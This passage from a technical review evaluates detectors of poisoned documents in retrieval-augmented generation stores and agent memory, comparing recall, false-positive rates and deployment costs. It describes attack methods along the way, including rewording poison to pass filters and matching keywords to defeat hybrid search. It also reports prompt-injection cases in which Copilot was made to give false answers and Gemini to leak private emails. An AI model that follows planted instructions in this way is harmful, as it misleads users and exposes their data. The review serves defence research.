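Pathak and Sharma compare this 100% with the 4.2% that their classifier achieved at write time, but the two tests may not have been equally difficult. They do not say whether the 300 legitimate uploads were ordinary or matched. If the uploads were ordinary, the fair comparison is with the write-time classifier's AUROC of 1.00 on ordinary uploads. Matched uploads would probably be harder for the read-time detector too. They lie far from most queries, so few queries would retrieve them, and the detector treats that pattern as suspicious. A legitimate manual for a machine that only one engineer uses would look suspicious for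 the same reason.

The detector also needs time to collect queries, because a newly uploaded document, legitimate or not, has been retrieved for few questions or none. If the system waits for more queries, the victim may receive the false answer first, but if it flags documents immediately, it may flag many legitimate ones.

Pathak and Sharma list several conditions under which the signal becomes weaker:

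- Many users ask about the question that the attacker targets.
- The poison affects several questions that users often ask.
- The documents have been in the store long enough that the detector no longer treats them as new.
- Someone sends artificial queries to make the documents look popular.

They do not report how much recall falls under any of these conditions. The first condition may be common, because an attacker who wants to mislead many people has a reason to choose a popular question.

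Waiting until read time to check for poisoned documents is not enough. Dahal and Xiong's retrieval-score detectors failed when all five retrieved documents were poisoned. Even with thresholds that allowed 20% false positives, none intercepted more than four of the 96 outputs containing the attacker's answer. When poisoned documents fill all the results, a detector needs information from outside them, such as which other queries retrieve the same documents.

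### How both results can hold

The gradient coupling theorem describes how a single poisoned entry's alarm score changes when its embedding moves. It does not cover legitimate entries, so it puts no limit on false alarms. A detector that rejected everything close to a recent query would satisfy the theorem, but it would also reject the note that answers the user's question. Pathak and Sharma's bound concerns the overlap between poisoned and legitimate entries, so the two proofs do not contradict each other.

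*MEMSAD* contains a version of the same limit. Gowda proves that if legitimate and poisoned scores follow normal distributions with the same spread, calibration cannot reduce the error below a certain minimum. When the two kinds of entry are equally common, this minimum is (1 − TV) / 2, where TV is the total variation distance between their score distributions. Under these assumptions, the detector's AUROC of 0.91 for MINJA would correspond to a distance of about 0.67 and a minimum error of about 17%. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the detector could catch only about 35% of the poisoned entries. These figures apply to Gowda's score, and a detector with more information could do better.

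The two preprints also differ in what they assume the defender knows. Gowda's guarantee requires the victim's query to be in the list of recent queries. Pathak and Sharma assume that the detector has no information about the target question or what users want to know. Their conclusion that defence must move beyond write time is broader than their evidence, because a system already in use has a log of past queries when a new document arrives. The defender can check that log for earlier questions about the document's subject.

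The inequality would still hold for a write-time detector that used such a log, but the distance between attacks and legitimate uploads might be larger than in Pathak and Sharma's tests. Any increase would depend on how closely real answers resemble poison aimed at the same questions. A log would help least with new subjects, because the attacks and the matched uploads would both concern questions that nobody had asked yet.

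## Comparison with detectors that use text, queries or model activity

*Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP* criticizes detectors that use only embeddings, mainly because poisoned and relevant documents both lie close to the question. Its own detector, GMTP, examines the words that bring a document close to the question. Other detectors hide parts of the text, or monitor the models that rank passages and write the answer. Most of these detectors need the user's question, which isn't available when a document is stored.

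### Which words bring a document close to the question

GMTP checks the ten documents that the retriever returns for a question:

1. For each token in a document, GMTP calculates how strongly a small change in that token would change the similarity to the question.
2. It selects up to ten tokens with the strongest effect.
3. It hides each of these tokens in turn, and BERT, a small language model that can fill gaps in text, estimates the probability of the original token.
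4. It averages the five lowest probabilities.
5. It removes the document if this average is less than a tenth of the average for a sample of relevant documents.

The last word of "refunds take five working days" is easy to guess from the others. Words that an attacker has chosen only to raise the similarity are rarely as easy to guess. On Natural Questions, the average probability of words given their surroundings was at most 0.03% for poisoned documents, about 30% for relevant clean documents and about 18% for other clean documents.

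The researchers compared GMTP with two simpler filters. One uses the length of the embedding, and the other uses perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a language model to predict. The table gives the share of retrieved poison that each filter removed on Natural Questions, with an encoder called DPR:

| Attack | Embedding length | Perplexity | GMTP |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 1.9% | 99.6% | 100% |
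| Phantom | −2.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Adversarial Decoding | 0% | 54.8% | 100% |

The value is probably negative because the system replaced each removed document with the next best match, which could also be poisoned. Adversarial Decoding produces more natural wording than the other two attacks, so perplexity missed nearly half of its documents. On HotpotQA and MS MARCO, GMTP removed at least 99.9% of the retrieved poisoned documents from all three attacks.

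This is a fair comparison of text and embedding signals because the attacks and documents were the same, but it includes only the simplest embedding test, the length test, and not Mahalanobis distance. The length test also did well with Contriever, as in the earlier experiments, so its failure here is better evidence about the encoder than about embeddings in general.

GMTP was compared with TrustRAG, which combines embedding clusters with a language model's judgement. On Natural Questions, the PoisonedRAG attack succeeded for 80% of questions without a defence, 11.5% with TrustRAG and 3.5% with GMTP. Without an attack, accuracy was 59.5% with no defence, 36% with TrustRAG and 56.5% with GMTP.

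A comparison with write-time detectors is harder. GMTP missed a smaller share of PoisonedRAG's documents than Jin and colleagues' CleanBase did, but GMTP's rate covers only poisoned documents that were retrieved in the top ten, and the two studies used different encoders.

GMTP's main results do not include a false-positive rate. With no attack, the filter lowered a standard score for ranking relevant documents on MS MARCO from 0.171 to between 0.114 and 0.132, so it must have removed a fair number of useful documents.

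All three attacks adjusted their wording to raise the similarity. The researchers expect GMTP to have difficulty detecting false information in ordinary prose, but argue that an attacker can't be sure the system will retrieve such text. Zou and colleagues' unadjusted false passages still succeeded for most questions, though, so this gap is serious.

GMTP can't run at write time in its published form because step 1 needs the question. A defender could use the nearest sentinel query instead, but the words that matter for that query might differ from those that matter for the attacker's target.

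### Hiding parts of a document

Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (2025), in *RAGPart & RAGMask*, a preprint, look for short stretches of text that account for most of a document's similarity to the question. Their method RAGMask retrieves more documents than the system needs and hides one segment of each document at a time. It deletes a segment permanently if

sim(q, d) − sim(q, d without the segment) ≥ δ,

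where q is the question, d the document and δ a threshold. RAGMask then ranks the shortened documents again and passes on the best ones.

Suppose a document has a similarity of 0.80 and δ is 0.10. Hiding the first segment lowers the similarity to 0.78, so RAGMask keeps that segment. Hiding the last segment lowers it to 0.45, so RAGMask deletes that segment, and the document probably drops out of the results.

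The researchers tested RAGMask on Natural Questions and FiQA, with four encoders and four types of poison. It reduced the attacks' success in retrieval for all four types. RAGMask does not label documents as poisoned or clean, so they measured changes in retrieval instead of recall and false positives.

A perplexity filter did much worse on the more readable poison. Clean documents from Natural Questions had a perplexity of 143, compared with 119 for documents to which the attacker had added a copy of the question and 74 for those that a language model had paraphrased for the attack. Both kinds of poison were therefore easier to predict than clean text, so a filter that removes unpredictable text would keep them.

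The test suited RAGMask because the attacker started with documents on unrelated subjects, so one added segment provided nearly all of each document's similarity to the question. A false refund policy is about refunds throughout, so hiding one sentence would barely change its similarity to a question about refunds. Pathmanathan and colleagues acknowledge this limit, arguing that no defence at the retrieval stage can identify a document such as one that gives Berlin as the capital of France. RAGMask could also damage a long, legitimate manual in which only one sentence answers the question.

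RAGMask needs the question to measure each drop in similarity. It also reruns the encoder for every segment. With 20 candidate documents of ten segments each, that would mean 200 extra runs per question.

The companion method, RAGPart, can do much of its computation when documents are stored. It splits each document into fragments, embeds each fragment, and averages different combinations of the embeddings. With five fragments in groups of three, each document gets ten averaged embeddings. The system searches all ten versions of the store and keeps the documents that appear most often, which weakens poison confined to one fragment. RAGPart reduced the attacks' success slightly more than RAGMask did, but also did slightly more harm to ordinary retrieval. This result suggests that embeddings computed at write time can help defend against poisoning even if they do not identify the poisoned documents.

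### Activity inside a reranker

Many RAG systems use a second model, a reranker, to improve the order of the retrieved passages. A common type, the cross-encoder, reads the question and a passage together, whereas an ordinary encoder handles each separately. In *Defending RAG Against Knowledge Poisoning Using Cross-Encoder Activation Signals*, Moradi, Noughabi and colleagues (2026) detect poison using a cross-encoder's activations, the numbers it calculates internally. The study appeared in the proceedings of the Canadian Conference on Artificial Intelligence.

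The detector CEG-RAG uses multi-instance learning, a method for training on data where labels can apply to groups of items. It learns to detect whether a set of retrieved passages contains poison and to identify the poisoned passages. It then replaces the suspicious passages before the model generates an answer.

On MS MARCO, Natural Questions and HotpotQA, CEG-RAG recognised more than 85% of poisoned sets and located more than 88.4% of poisoned passages. It reduced the attack's success rate by an average of 88.7%. The abstract gives the false-positive rate only as "very low", which could mean anything from a few false alarms a year to several a day, depending on how many questions the system receives.

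When a document is stored, CEG-RAG would not have the question or the other passages in the set. It also has to be trained on poisoned examples, so it could be less accurate on a new type of attack.

### Attention inside the answering model

When a language model writes an answer, attention weights determine how much each part of the input influences the next token. Tran and colleagues classify detectors that use such internal signals as generation-stage defences, which act after retrieval. The peer-reviewed study *Through the Stealth Lens* (2026) argues for using attention because, if a few poisoned passages control the answer, they must influence the model more than the benign ones do.

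Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Bites*, a preprint, turn this idea into a detector called D-SCAN. It adds up the attention that each document receives while the model writes its answer, divides by the document's length, and converts the results into shares w₁ to w_K. It then calculates the entropy

H = −Σ w_k log w_k.

Entropy (H) is highest when all documents receive equal attention. For five documents with 20% each, H is 1.61. If two poisoned documents receive 35% each and three clean ones 10% each, H falls to 1.43. D-SCAN feeds this and similar measurements into a simple classifier trained on clean and poisoned examples.

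In the tests, each question had five retrieved passages, and PoisonedRAG documents replaced two of them in the poisoned version. The researchers compared D-SCAN with RevPRAG, which uses the answering model's internal activity, and with language models that judged the passages without special training. The AUROCs on three question sets were:

| Detector | 2Wiki | HotpotQA | Musique |
|---|---|---|---|
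| D-SCAN, ten answers per question | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| D-SCAN, one answer per question | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5-7B as judge | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| RevPRAG | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.74 |

With one answer per question, D-SCAN was only slightly ahead of Qwen2.5-7B, and its F1 was lower on all three sets. Monitoring attention therefore seems to have only a small advantage here. However, Qwen2.5-7B may have been a lucky choice, since two larger Qwen models did much worse.

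Ren and colleagues do not give a false-positive rate. D-SCAN's F1 on 2Wiki was 0.86 with ten answers. Because the test had equal numbers of clean and poisoned cases, that score is consistent with a recall of 86% and a false-positive rate of 14%, among other combinations.

The choice of questions probably also helped D-SCAN. All three sets consist of questions that require facts from several documents, so the model normally spreads its attention across them. A question about how long a refund takes needs only one document. Attention to that document would be high even without an attack, and D-SCAN might treat this as a warning sign.

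D-SCAN cannot check a document when it is stored because it needs the question, the other retrieved passages and an answer in progress. It also needs the attention weights, which operators who use a commercial model over the internet usually cannot see.

### Three signals on the same cases

*Towards Unsupervised Adversarial Document Detection in Retrieval Augmented Generation Systems* (Levi, 2026), a preprint with preliminary results, compares embeddings directly with other signals. The experiment used 100 HotpotQA questions, PoisonedRAG documents and the model Llama-3.1-8B. For each question, the model summarised up to ten combinations of clean documents, and Levi recorded each summary's embedding, the activity in the model's last layer, and an entropy-based measure of the model's uncertainty. Levi then replaced one or more of the documents with poisoned ones and tested whether any of these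 three measurements became an outlier.

| Signal | Detected, of 2,496 poisoned cases |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty | 2,010 (81%) |
| Embedding of the summary | 1,972 (79%) |
| Activity in the last layer | 1,950 (78%) |

The uncertainty measure found every case that either of the other signals found, so adding embeddings did not increase recall. Embeddings could still help confirm an alarm, or be useful when the operator cannot see the probabilities needed to calculate uncertainty. Levi did not measure false positives, so the comparison does not show which signal would be most practical.

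These are embeddings of the generated summaries, whereas a write-time detector would use the embedding of the stored document, so the result is only indirect evidence about such detectors.

Levi's method is the only one of these model-based detectors that works without the user's question. The test found the same number of cases when the model answered the target question instead of writing a summary. A system could in principle summarise each new document together with trusted documents on the same subject before saving it. This would require running a language model on every upload, and a new subject might have no trusted documents.

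### TriShieldRAG's check on new documents

Some detectors combine embeddings with other signals. Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *TriShieldRAG*, a preprint, describe a defence with three layers. The first is a check on new documents, with the score

score = max{ r, t, 0.7 o + 0.3 max(r, t) }.

Here r measures repetition, t scores suspicious text patterns, and o is the outlier term, 1 minus the cosine similarity to the average document. The check blocks a document if the score is at least 0.5. One of the text patterns is an exact copy of the target question, but a real system would not know that question when the document arrives.

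The complete defence reduced PoisonedRAG's success rate on Natural Questions from 79% to 1%, and nearly all of the reduction came from the check on new documents. However, the embedding signal, o, contributed nothing. It was always zero because the software never calculated the average document. All 500 poisoned documents scored exactly 0.5, only because they contained the target question.

The researchers then tested an attacker who knew about this rule and changed the documents' formatting but not their false claims. All 500 documents passed the check. The attack succeeded for 62% of questions with the complete defence and 56% without it. On HotpotQA, the rates were 85% with the defence and 86% without it.

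Of the other two layers, one compares the retrieved documents and the other takes a vote among three language models. Both failed even though the poisoned documents carried a source label identifying them as poisoned. When all five retrieved documents were poisoned, the models' answers agreed almost completely, and the attack succeeded for 99% of questions.

Mohanty and colleagues suggest that a working outlier term might have changed the result. The documents that passed had max(r, t) values of 0.10 to 0.31. A rough estimate from the paper's formula is that the outlier term would have blocked them only if their cosine similarity to the average document had been below about 0.33 to 0.42.

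Many legitimate documents could also fall below that limit. If the average similarity between two texts is s, a typical text has a cosine of about √s to the overall average. Pathak and Sharma measured an average similarity of 0.06 between queries with MiniLM, which would give a cosine of about 0.24. If documents behaved the same way, o would be 0.76 and the score at least 0.53, so the check would block a typical clean document. TriShieldRAG uses a different encoder, but switching on the outlier term without first calibrating it on clean documents could still make the defence unusable.

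### Five signals in a trust score

Giri, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy RAG*, a conference paper, describe an evaluation agent that checks retrieved documents and the answer. Its poison detector combines five signals:

- suspicious phrases, such as commands to ignore earlier instructions;
- unusual formatting or repetition;
- contradictions within a document;
- contradictions between documents;
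- the distance of a document's embedding from the average of the retrieved batch.

The agent then calculates a trust score,

T = 0.40 F + 0.35 C + 0.25 (1 − P),

where F measures how well the documents support the answer, C how well they agree with one another, and P the estimated probability of poison. It lowers the score further when P is above 0.7, and treats the case as poisoned if the result is below 0.5.

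Each test on the question set TruthfulQA had 15 poisoned and 85 clean cases. The agent found all 15 poisoned cases when the attacker inserted commands, 8 when the attacker added contradictions, 3 when the changes were subtle, and none when the attacker replaced names or numbers.

Replacing one number in a document barely changes its embedding. Mohanty and colleagues cite an experiment in which the embeddings before and after such edits had a cosine similarity above 0.999. Distance from the average embedding would therefore be of little use for detecting a false price or deadline.

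On a mixture of the four attacks, the agent found six of the 15 poisoned cases and raised no false alarms. The poison detector alone found eight and raised two false alarms. Giri and colleagues tested the effect of removing the factual check, the consistency measure and the poison detector, but not of removing each of the five signals, so their results do not show what the embedding signal contributes.

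With Llama 3.3 70B as the answering model, accuracy, precision and recall were the same with an encoder that produces 384 numbers per text as with one that produces 1,024. This is weak evidence that the embedding signal had little influence on the verdicts. With only 15 poisoned cases, a small effect could easily go unnoticed, and the encoder also determines which documents the agent sees, so replacing it doesn't test the signal alone.

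Poisoned documents can easily distort the batch average. If four of five retrieved documents are poisoned and similar to each other, the average lies close to them and the clean document becomes the outlier. There is no retrieved batch when a document is being stored, so a defender would need to compare it with something else, such as the stored documents nearest to it. The checks for phrases, formatting and contradictions within a document need only its text, so they could run before the system saves it.

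The agent's accuracy also depended on the data. On FEVER, it classified 73% of cases correctly, which is lower than the 85% it would have reached by calling every case clean. The full evaluation took about 15 seconds per question.

### The detectors side by side

The table includes two of the embedding detectors from earlier sections. It leaves out Thornton's query-pattern score and Pathak and Sharma's read-time detector, both of which use records of the queries that retrieve a document. The recall figures come from different attacks and count different things, so a higher number does not by itself mean a better detector.

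| Signal and detector | Information needed | Stage | Reported recall | False-positive rate | Dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from clean documents (Mahalanobis) | Clean documents for the protected questions | Write time | Over 98% with two encoders | 5% of the calibration documents, by design | Three medical collections |
| Groups of similar embeddings (CleanBase) | All stored documents | Scan before use | 90% | 1.8% | Natural Questions |
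| Improbable key words (GMTP) | Question and access to the encoder | Read time | At least 99.9% of retrieved poison | Not given | Natural Questions, HotpotQA, MS MARCO |
| Loss of similarity after masking (RAGMask) | Question | Read time | Not measured | Not measured | Natural Questions, FiQA |
| Activity in a reranker (CEG-RAG) | Question, retrieved passages and examples of poison | Read time | Over 85% of poisoned sets | "Very low" | MS MARCO, Natural Questions, HotpotQA |
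| Attention in the answering model (D-SCAN) | Question, passages, answer and attention weights | Answer time | Not given; AUROC 0.83 to 0.93 | Not given | 2Wiki, HotpotQA, Musique |
| Uncertainty in a summary (Levi's test) | Clean documents and token probabilities | After retrieval; possible at write time | 81% | Not measured | HotpotQA |
| Text patterns, with an inactive embedding term (TriShieldRAG's first layer) | Document text and target question | Write time | Poison blocked for 99% of questions; none blocked after reformatting | Not given | Natural Questions |
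| Five signals and a check of the answer (Trustworthy RAG) | Question, passages and answer | Read and answer time | 40% on mixed attacks | 0 of 85 | TruthfulQA |

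## Evidence from production systems

Researchers tested the detectors in the comparison above on datasets they had prepared themselves, so they knew which documents were poisoned. A company with a store in use doesn't know this, and its documents and users keep changing. Several papers and announcements claim evidence from "production", but the word can refer to four different things:

- a detector running on live traffic, meaning the entries that people and programs add to a store in use;
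- a test on public data as large as a real company's store;
- a tool that a company offers for use in production;
- an attack on a real product.

### Live traffic

None of the studies or company announcements described in these sections gives the recall or false-positive rate of an embedding detector on live traffic. Companies may have measured these rates without publishing them.

The false-positive rate would be fairly easy to measure. A company could run a detector for a month without blocking anything and count the documents it flags. If poison is rare, the share of all documents that it flags will be close to the false-positive rate, so the company could estimate the rate without checking the flagged documents.

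Recall is much harder to measure, because nobody knows which of the accepted documents are poisoned. Suppose that 100,000 documents arrive, ten of them are poisoned and the detector misses five. If staff checked 1,000 accepted documents at random, they would have only about a 5% chance of finding any of the five. To estimate recall, the company would need to plant harmless test documents that imitate an attack, and the result would depend on which attacks it imitated.

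### One million web passages

In what they call a "production validation", Habler and colleagues ran Cisco's hub scanner on one million passages from MS MARCO, a public research dataset of 8.8 million passages from Bing search results. The passages are real web text, but the researchers planted no hubs among them, so the test measures only how high clean passages score.

| Items | Score |
|---|---|
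| 99% of the clean passages | Below 2.3 |
| 99.9% of the clean passages | Below 5.0 |
| The 1,000 highest-scoring clean passages | Below 10 |
| Hubs planted in separate tests with about 5,000 items each | 13 to 17 |

Habler and colleagues report a 5.8-fold separation between hubs and clean data. This is roughly the lowest hub score divided by 2.3, the 99th percentile of the clean scores, and it is neither a recall nor a false-positive rate. The other 1% of clean passages, or 10,000, scored above 2.3. The highest-scoring clean passages matter more because they cause false alarms. They scored up to 10, so the gap between them and the weakest hubs could be as small as 1.3-fold.

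The result is still good evidence about false alarms. The researchers suggest investigating items that score above 10, and at that threshold the scanner would have flagged none of the million passages. However, its default labels mark the top 1% of any store as high risk, which here would be 10,000 clean passages.

It is unclear how many hubs a threshold of 10 would catch in a store this large. With 10,000 sample queries and 20 results each, an item appears 40 times on average in a store of 5,000, but only 0.2 times in a store of a million. A hub's score depends on how it compares with the other items, so in the larger store it might be well outside the range of 13 to 17. In addition, most of the planted hubs were images, while this store holds text. Planting some text hubs among the million passages would have shown how many the threshold catches.

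The test may also have understated false alarms in real use, because its sample queries were again stored passages and cluster centres. With real questions as queries, passages that answer many of them could score higher. This is a serious possibility because Pathak and Sharma's gate held back most of the natural hubs in both of their collections.

### A vendor's public documentation

*Semantic Chameleon* includes a "production case study" with 156,777 public technical documents from a major network security vendor. Thornton stored them using MiniLM embeddings and tested whether the retriever would return planted documents in three scenarios, about VPNs, firewall rules and detecting threats on individual computers.

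Planted documents that Thornton had prepared for other collections never appeared in the results. When he adapted them to the vendor's collection and its encoder, they ranked first or second in all three scenarios. With only three scenarios, a perfect result is compatible with a true success rate as low as 29%, and he calls the study illustrative.

Thornton gives two reasons why the unadapted documents failed. The vendor's documents have unusual vocabulary and formatting, and he had prepared the planted documents for a different encoder. Because both differed, the experiment can't show which mattered more. He suggests that defenders use less common encoders, but this would help only while the attacker didn't know which one they used.

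The case study did not run any of his detectors. Running them would have been a useful test, because firewall manuals often explain how to disable or bypass a security check, much like the security posts on which his detectors did poorly.

### Demonstrations on Copilot and Gemini

Attacks on real products show that their stores can accept hostile text. Habler and colleagues describe how the security research group Zenity Labs used a single document to make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers from a company's files, confidently give false information. The security firm Noma Security placed hidden instructions in one shared Google Doc, which caused Google's Gemini search to leak private emails and documents without the victim clicking anything.

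In Cisco's blog post, Chang and colleagues call both cases "real-world incidents". But security researchers discovered and disclosed both, so we can't infer from them how often criminals attack such stores.

The blog post also presents them as examples of the hub problem that Cisco's scanner addresses. The descriptions mention a crafted document and hidden instructions, but not a document that the retriever returned for unusually many queries. Neither description includes embedding measurements, so we can't tell whether an embedding detector would have flagged the documents.

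### What OWASP recommends

OWASP, a non-profit organisation known for its lists of software security risks, covers this subject in its list for applications that use language models. OWASP's *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses* describes data poisoning alongside data leaks and the recovery of private text from embeddings. It makes four recommendations:

1. Operators should control who can access which data, and keep the data of different user groups apart.
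2. They should accept data only from trusted and verified sources, and regularly check the store for hidden code and poisoning.
3. They should review data carefully when they combine it from different sources, and label it by access level.
4. They should keep permanent logs of what the system retrieves.

None of these mentions looking for unusual embeddings. OWASP's example of poisoning is a job application with instructions in white text on a white background. It proposes extracting text in a way that reveals hidden content and validating every document before adding it to the store. This addresses hidden instructions, but it would not reveal a false statement in visible text.

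The OWASP entry cites three sources on poisoning, which support the claim that it is possible. Two concern an attack called ConfusedPilot, and the third is titled *How RAG Poisoning Made Llama3 Racist!*. The entry cites no measurements of how well its recommended defences work against poisoning.

OWASP (2026) released a new edition of the list in August. Vector and embedding weaknesses fell from eighth place to ninth, and the scope of the entry did not change, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a summary by a company that sells security software. The ranking used recorded incidents for the first time. OWASP collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and could classify 6,639 of them. These count for a quarter of the ranking, and a vote among practitioners counts for the rest.

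Practitioners voted prompt injection the greatest risk, but it would not have reached the top ten in a ranking based only on incident data. Invicti attributes the low count to working defences. It could also mean that victims don't notice attacks, or that nobody records them in a vulnerability database. Poisoning is especially easy to overlook because a false answer from a poisoned document looks much like an ordinary model mistake. Misinformation ranked near the top of the incident data, but the summary does not include the number of those cases that began with a poisoned store.

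### What vector databases offer

*VectorSmuggle* (Wanger, 2026), a preprint from May, surveyed the documentation of seven vector stores: Qdrant, Pinecone, Weaviate, Milvus, Chroma, pgvector and FAISS. Most offered access controls and encrypted connections, but none had a built-in check for abnormal embeddings when they are stored. The survey doesn't count checks that operators build themselves, and vendors may have added features since May.

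Wanger has an interest in this gap because he proposes a product-like remedy for it, a signature scheme called VectorPin. He also studies a different threat, in which an employee smuggles out confidential data by hiding it in embeddings, changing their numbers after the encoder has produced them. Isolation Forest and another standard outlier detector caught most changes that clearly altered an embedding's direction, with AUROCs of at least 0.85, but did no better than guessing on small rotations.

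These rates do not apply to poisoned documents, whose embeddings are unaltered encoder output. VectorPin also fails to detect them. It signs each embedding together with a fingerprint of the source text and the name of the encoder, so later tampering invalidates the signature. But if an attacker submits a false document, the system will encode it correctly and sign it. Wanger acknowledges this limit and recommends separate checks on documents before they enter the store.

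He says vector databases lack built-in checks because companies first used them for recommendations and public search, where the embeddings were not confidential and few people thought about tampering. The false-positive rates in the earlier sections suggest another reason. A database vendor doesn't know which encoder, documents or questions a customer will have, so it can't choose one threshold that would work for everyone.

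Operators can add an embedding check themselves. Cisco's scanner examines entries already in the store and works with four of the seven stores in Wanger's survey: FAISS, Pinecone, Qdrant and Weaviate. Chang and colleagues recommend scanning the text of each flagged hub for malicious content.

### Checks on text and access

Other companies concentrate on the text. Roy's *Secure Your RAG Workflows with MongoDB Atlas + Enkrypt AI* describes a partnership between the database company MongoDB and the security firm Enkrypt AI. Before MongoDB stores data, Enkrypt AI's software checks it for prompt injections, personal data, malware, sexual content and forbidden keywords. Customers can also define what counts as off-topic for their store. Roy lists misinformation from poisoned data as a danger, but none of the listed checks tests whether a statement is true. The announcement gives no recall or false-positive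 rate.

AWS, Amazon's cloud division, advises operators of AI agents to check the form, meaning and context of content before it reaches the agent's memory. It also warns about instructions that an attacker has disguised by encoding them or by swapping letters for lookalikes. In its *Guide to the OWASP Top 10 for LLMs*, the search company Elastic addresses the entry on vector weaknesses with permissions for individual documents. These can limit which users receive a poisoned document, but they don't identify it.

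Help Net Security's *OWASP Agent Memory Guard* (2026) describes an open-source tool for agent memory. The tool screens what an agent writes to memory and reads from it, records what kind of source each entry came from, and can restore an earlier state of the memory, which is useful because any detector will miss some poison. The developers validated the tool on 40 hand-picked attack texts. Even a detector that caught all 40 could miss about 9% of similar texts, and it could do far worse on different ones.

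The security company Snyk goes further than OWASP's 2025 entry. Its training lesson recommends monitoring incoming embeddings for anomalies, along with a list of approved sources, digital signatures and human approval for suspicious documents. The lesson's main example is the list of approved sources, and anomaly detection is an additional measure, which seems a sensible order of priority.

### Hybrid search as a defence

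Many products combine embeddings with keyword search, mainly because this finds better documents. *Semantic Chameleon* tested whether it also protects against poisoning. The combined score is

score = α × (embedding similarity) + (1 − α) × (keyword match),

with both parts rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.

Each attack again used a pair of documents. With embeddings alone, both reached the top five in 19 of 50 attacks on the security posts. With hybrid search at an α of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, this never happened. Thornton therefore recommends hybrid search as the first line of defence, ahead of any detector.

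The protection disappeared when the attacker also took keywords into account. The system retrieved both documents in all 25 attacks. Thornton reports a success rate of 20% to 44% for these attacks because he counts an attack as successful only if the poison also stays out of the results for most ordinary questions. By that stricter measure, the original attack had succeeded 6% of the time with embeddings alone. These attacks did better than the original on both measures, although the comparison is not quite fair because they competed with only 2,000 posts instead of 67,941.

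Keyword search can make the problem worse, as it did in Gao and colleagues' experiments with Mem0. A poisoned note about a user's address contains the same keywords as a question about that address, so an attacker may match the question's keywords without trying.

### How many alarms are real

A company that installs a detector has to deal with its alarms. Suppose again that 100,000 documents arrive and ten of them are poisoned, and assume this time that the detector catches all ten. With P poisoned and L legitimate documents, the detector's precision is

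(recall × P) / (recall × P + false-positive rate × L).

At a false-positive rate of 1%, the 99,990 legitimate documents cause about 1,000 false alarms, so only one alarm in 101 is real. The result changes with the false-positive rate as follows:

| False-positive rate | False alarms | Real alarms | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5,000 | 10 | 1 in 501 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 10 | 1 in 101 |
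| 0.1% | 100 | 10 | 1 in 11 |
| 0.01% | 10 | 10 | 1 in 2 |

Xian and colleagues designed their medical detector for the false-positive rate in the first row. Perfect recall is unlikely at the strict threshold in the last row, so that row looks more manageable than it would probably be. At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, Thornton's query-pattern score found only a sixth of the poisoned documents among the security posts. With that recall, about one alarm in seven would be real, and eight of the ten poisoned documents would probably get through.

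If a reviewer needs five minutes per alarm, the 1,010 alarms at a rate of 1% take 84 hours, or about one working day for each poisoned document found. A bank might accept that workload, but a small shop probably wouldn't. By comparison, Pathak and Sharma's gate takes less than a millisecond of computing time per document.

If 10,000 documents arrive each day and 1% trigger an alarm, staff must review about 100 documents a day. One person can review 96 in eight hours, so the queue would grow by about four documents a day. Legitimate documents would wait longer and longer, and staff would be tempted to approve them without reading them.

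Reviewers also make mistakes. If the detector flags 90% of poisoned documents and a reviewer recognises 80% of those, only 72% are kept out of the store. Hidden commands are easy to recognise, but a reviewer can't easily spot a false refund period without knowing the correct one, so alarms may have to go to the department responsible for the subject. Even an expert may start to assume that the next alarm is false after a hundred false alarms in a row.

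### Reducing the number of reviews

A company can reduce the workload by checking only documents from less trusted sources. Suppose employees write 90,000 of the 100,000 documents and outsiders write the rest, including all ten poisoned ones. If the detector checks only the outsiders' documents, a false-positive rate of 1% gives about 100 false alarms, and one alarm in 11 is real. Checking all the documents with a tenth of the false-positive rate would give the same improvement. But checking only outsiders' documents offers no protection against a dishonest employee or a stolen account.

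A language model could also screen the flagged documents before a person sees them. In Gowda's tests, GPT-4o-mini took about 1.2 seconds to judge an entry. Judging documents one at a time, it would need 20 minutes for 1,010 flagged documents and 33 hours for all 100,000. If it kept 1% of the false alarms and all the poisoned documents, staff would have about 20 documents to review, half of them poisoned.

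That estimate is optimistic. The language model may flag the same documents as the embedding detector, and it can't recover poison that the first stage missed, as in Källman and Sjödahl's two-stage check. An embedding detector is therefore useful as a first stage mainly when a company has too many documents for a language model to read them all.

### Changing the encoder

A detection threshold is valid only for the encoder it was set with. When a company changes encoders, it has to re-embed every stored document, because embeddings from different encoders aren't comparable. It also has to recalculate every average, covariance matrix and threshold its detector uses.

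A threshold set for one embedding model could be badly wrong for another. Suppose a detector flags entries with a similarity above 0.6 to any recent query. With MiniLM, a score that high might reasonably indicate an unusually close match. With E5-large, the average similarity between two queries is 0.74, so the detector might flag nearly everything.

Recalibrating a detector when the encoder changes restores its false-positive rate but not necessarily its recall. CleanBase calculates its threshold from the similarities in each store, so it adjusts to a new encoder automatically, but it still missed nearly all the poison with one of the encoders tested. A company therefore needs to test with planted poisoned documents as well as clean ones whenever it changes encoders. Otherwise, the number of alarms could look normal even though the detector has stopped catching poison.

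A few undetected poisoned documents in the calibration set do little harm, but a larger number can cause the detector to miss similar poison. Suppose that a company sets its threshold so that 50 of 5,000 calibration documents exceed it, and that ten poisoned documents in the set score higher than all the legitimate ones. Only 40 legitimate documents then exceed the threshold, a false-positive rate of 0.8%. The threshold is slightly higher than it would be without the poison, but the detector would still flag similar poison. With 100 such poisoned documents in the set, the threshold would lie in the middle of their scores, and about half of any similar poison would pass.

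The company also has to decide what to do about documents already in the store. If it runs the recalibrated detector on a million of them at a false-positive rate of 1%, staff will face about 10,000 false alarms at once. It could exempt documents that reviewers have already approved and work through the others gradually. Exempting the whole store would be easier, but any poison that the old detector missed would stay there.

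Compression can cause a similar problem. Wanger notes that vector databases often compress embeddings to save space. Mild compression hardly changes their direction, but stronger methods lose much more information. A detector that compares new, uncompressed embeddings with compressed old ones might flag a document because of this difference, so the company should calibrate it on the same combination of compressed and uncompressed embeddings that it will compare in use.

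### Stores split across servers and customers

Pathak and Sharma pointed out that dividing a store among several servers can hide a group of poisoned documents. Dividing the store also affects detectors that count how many sample queries would retrieve a document.

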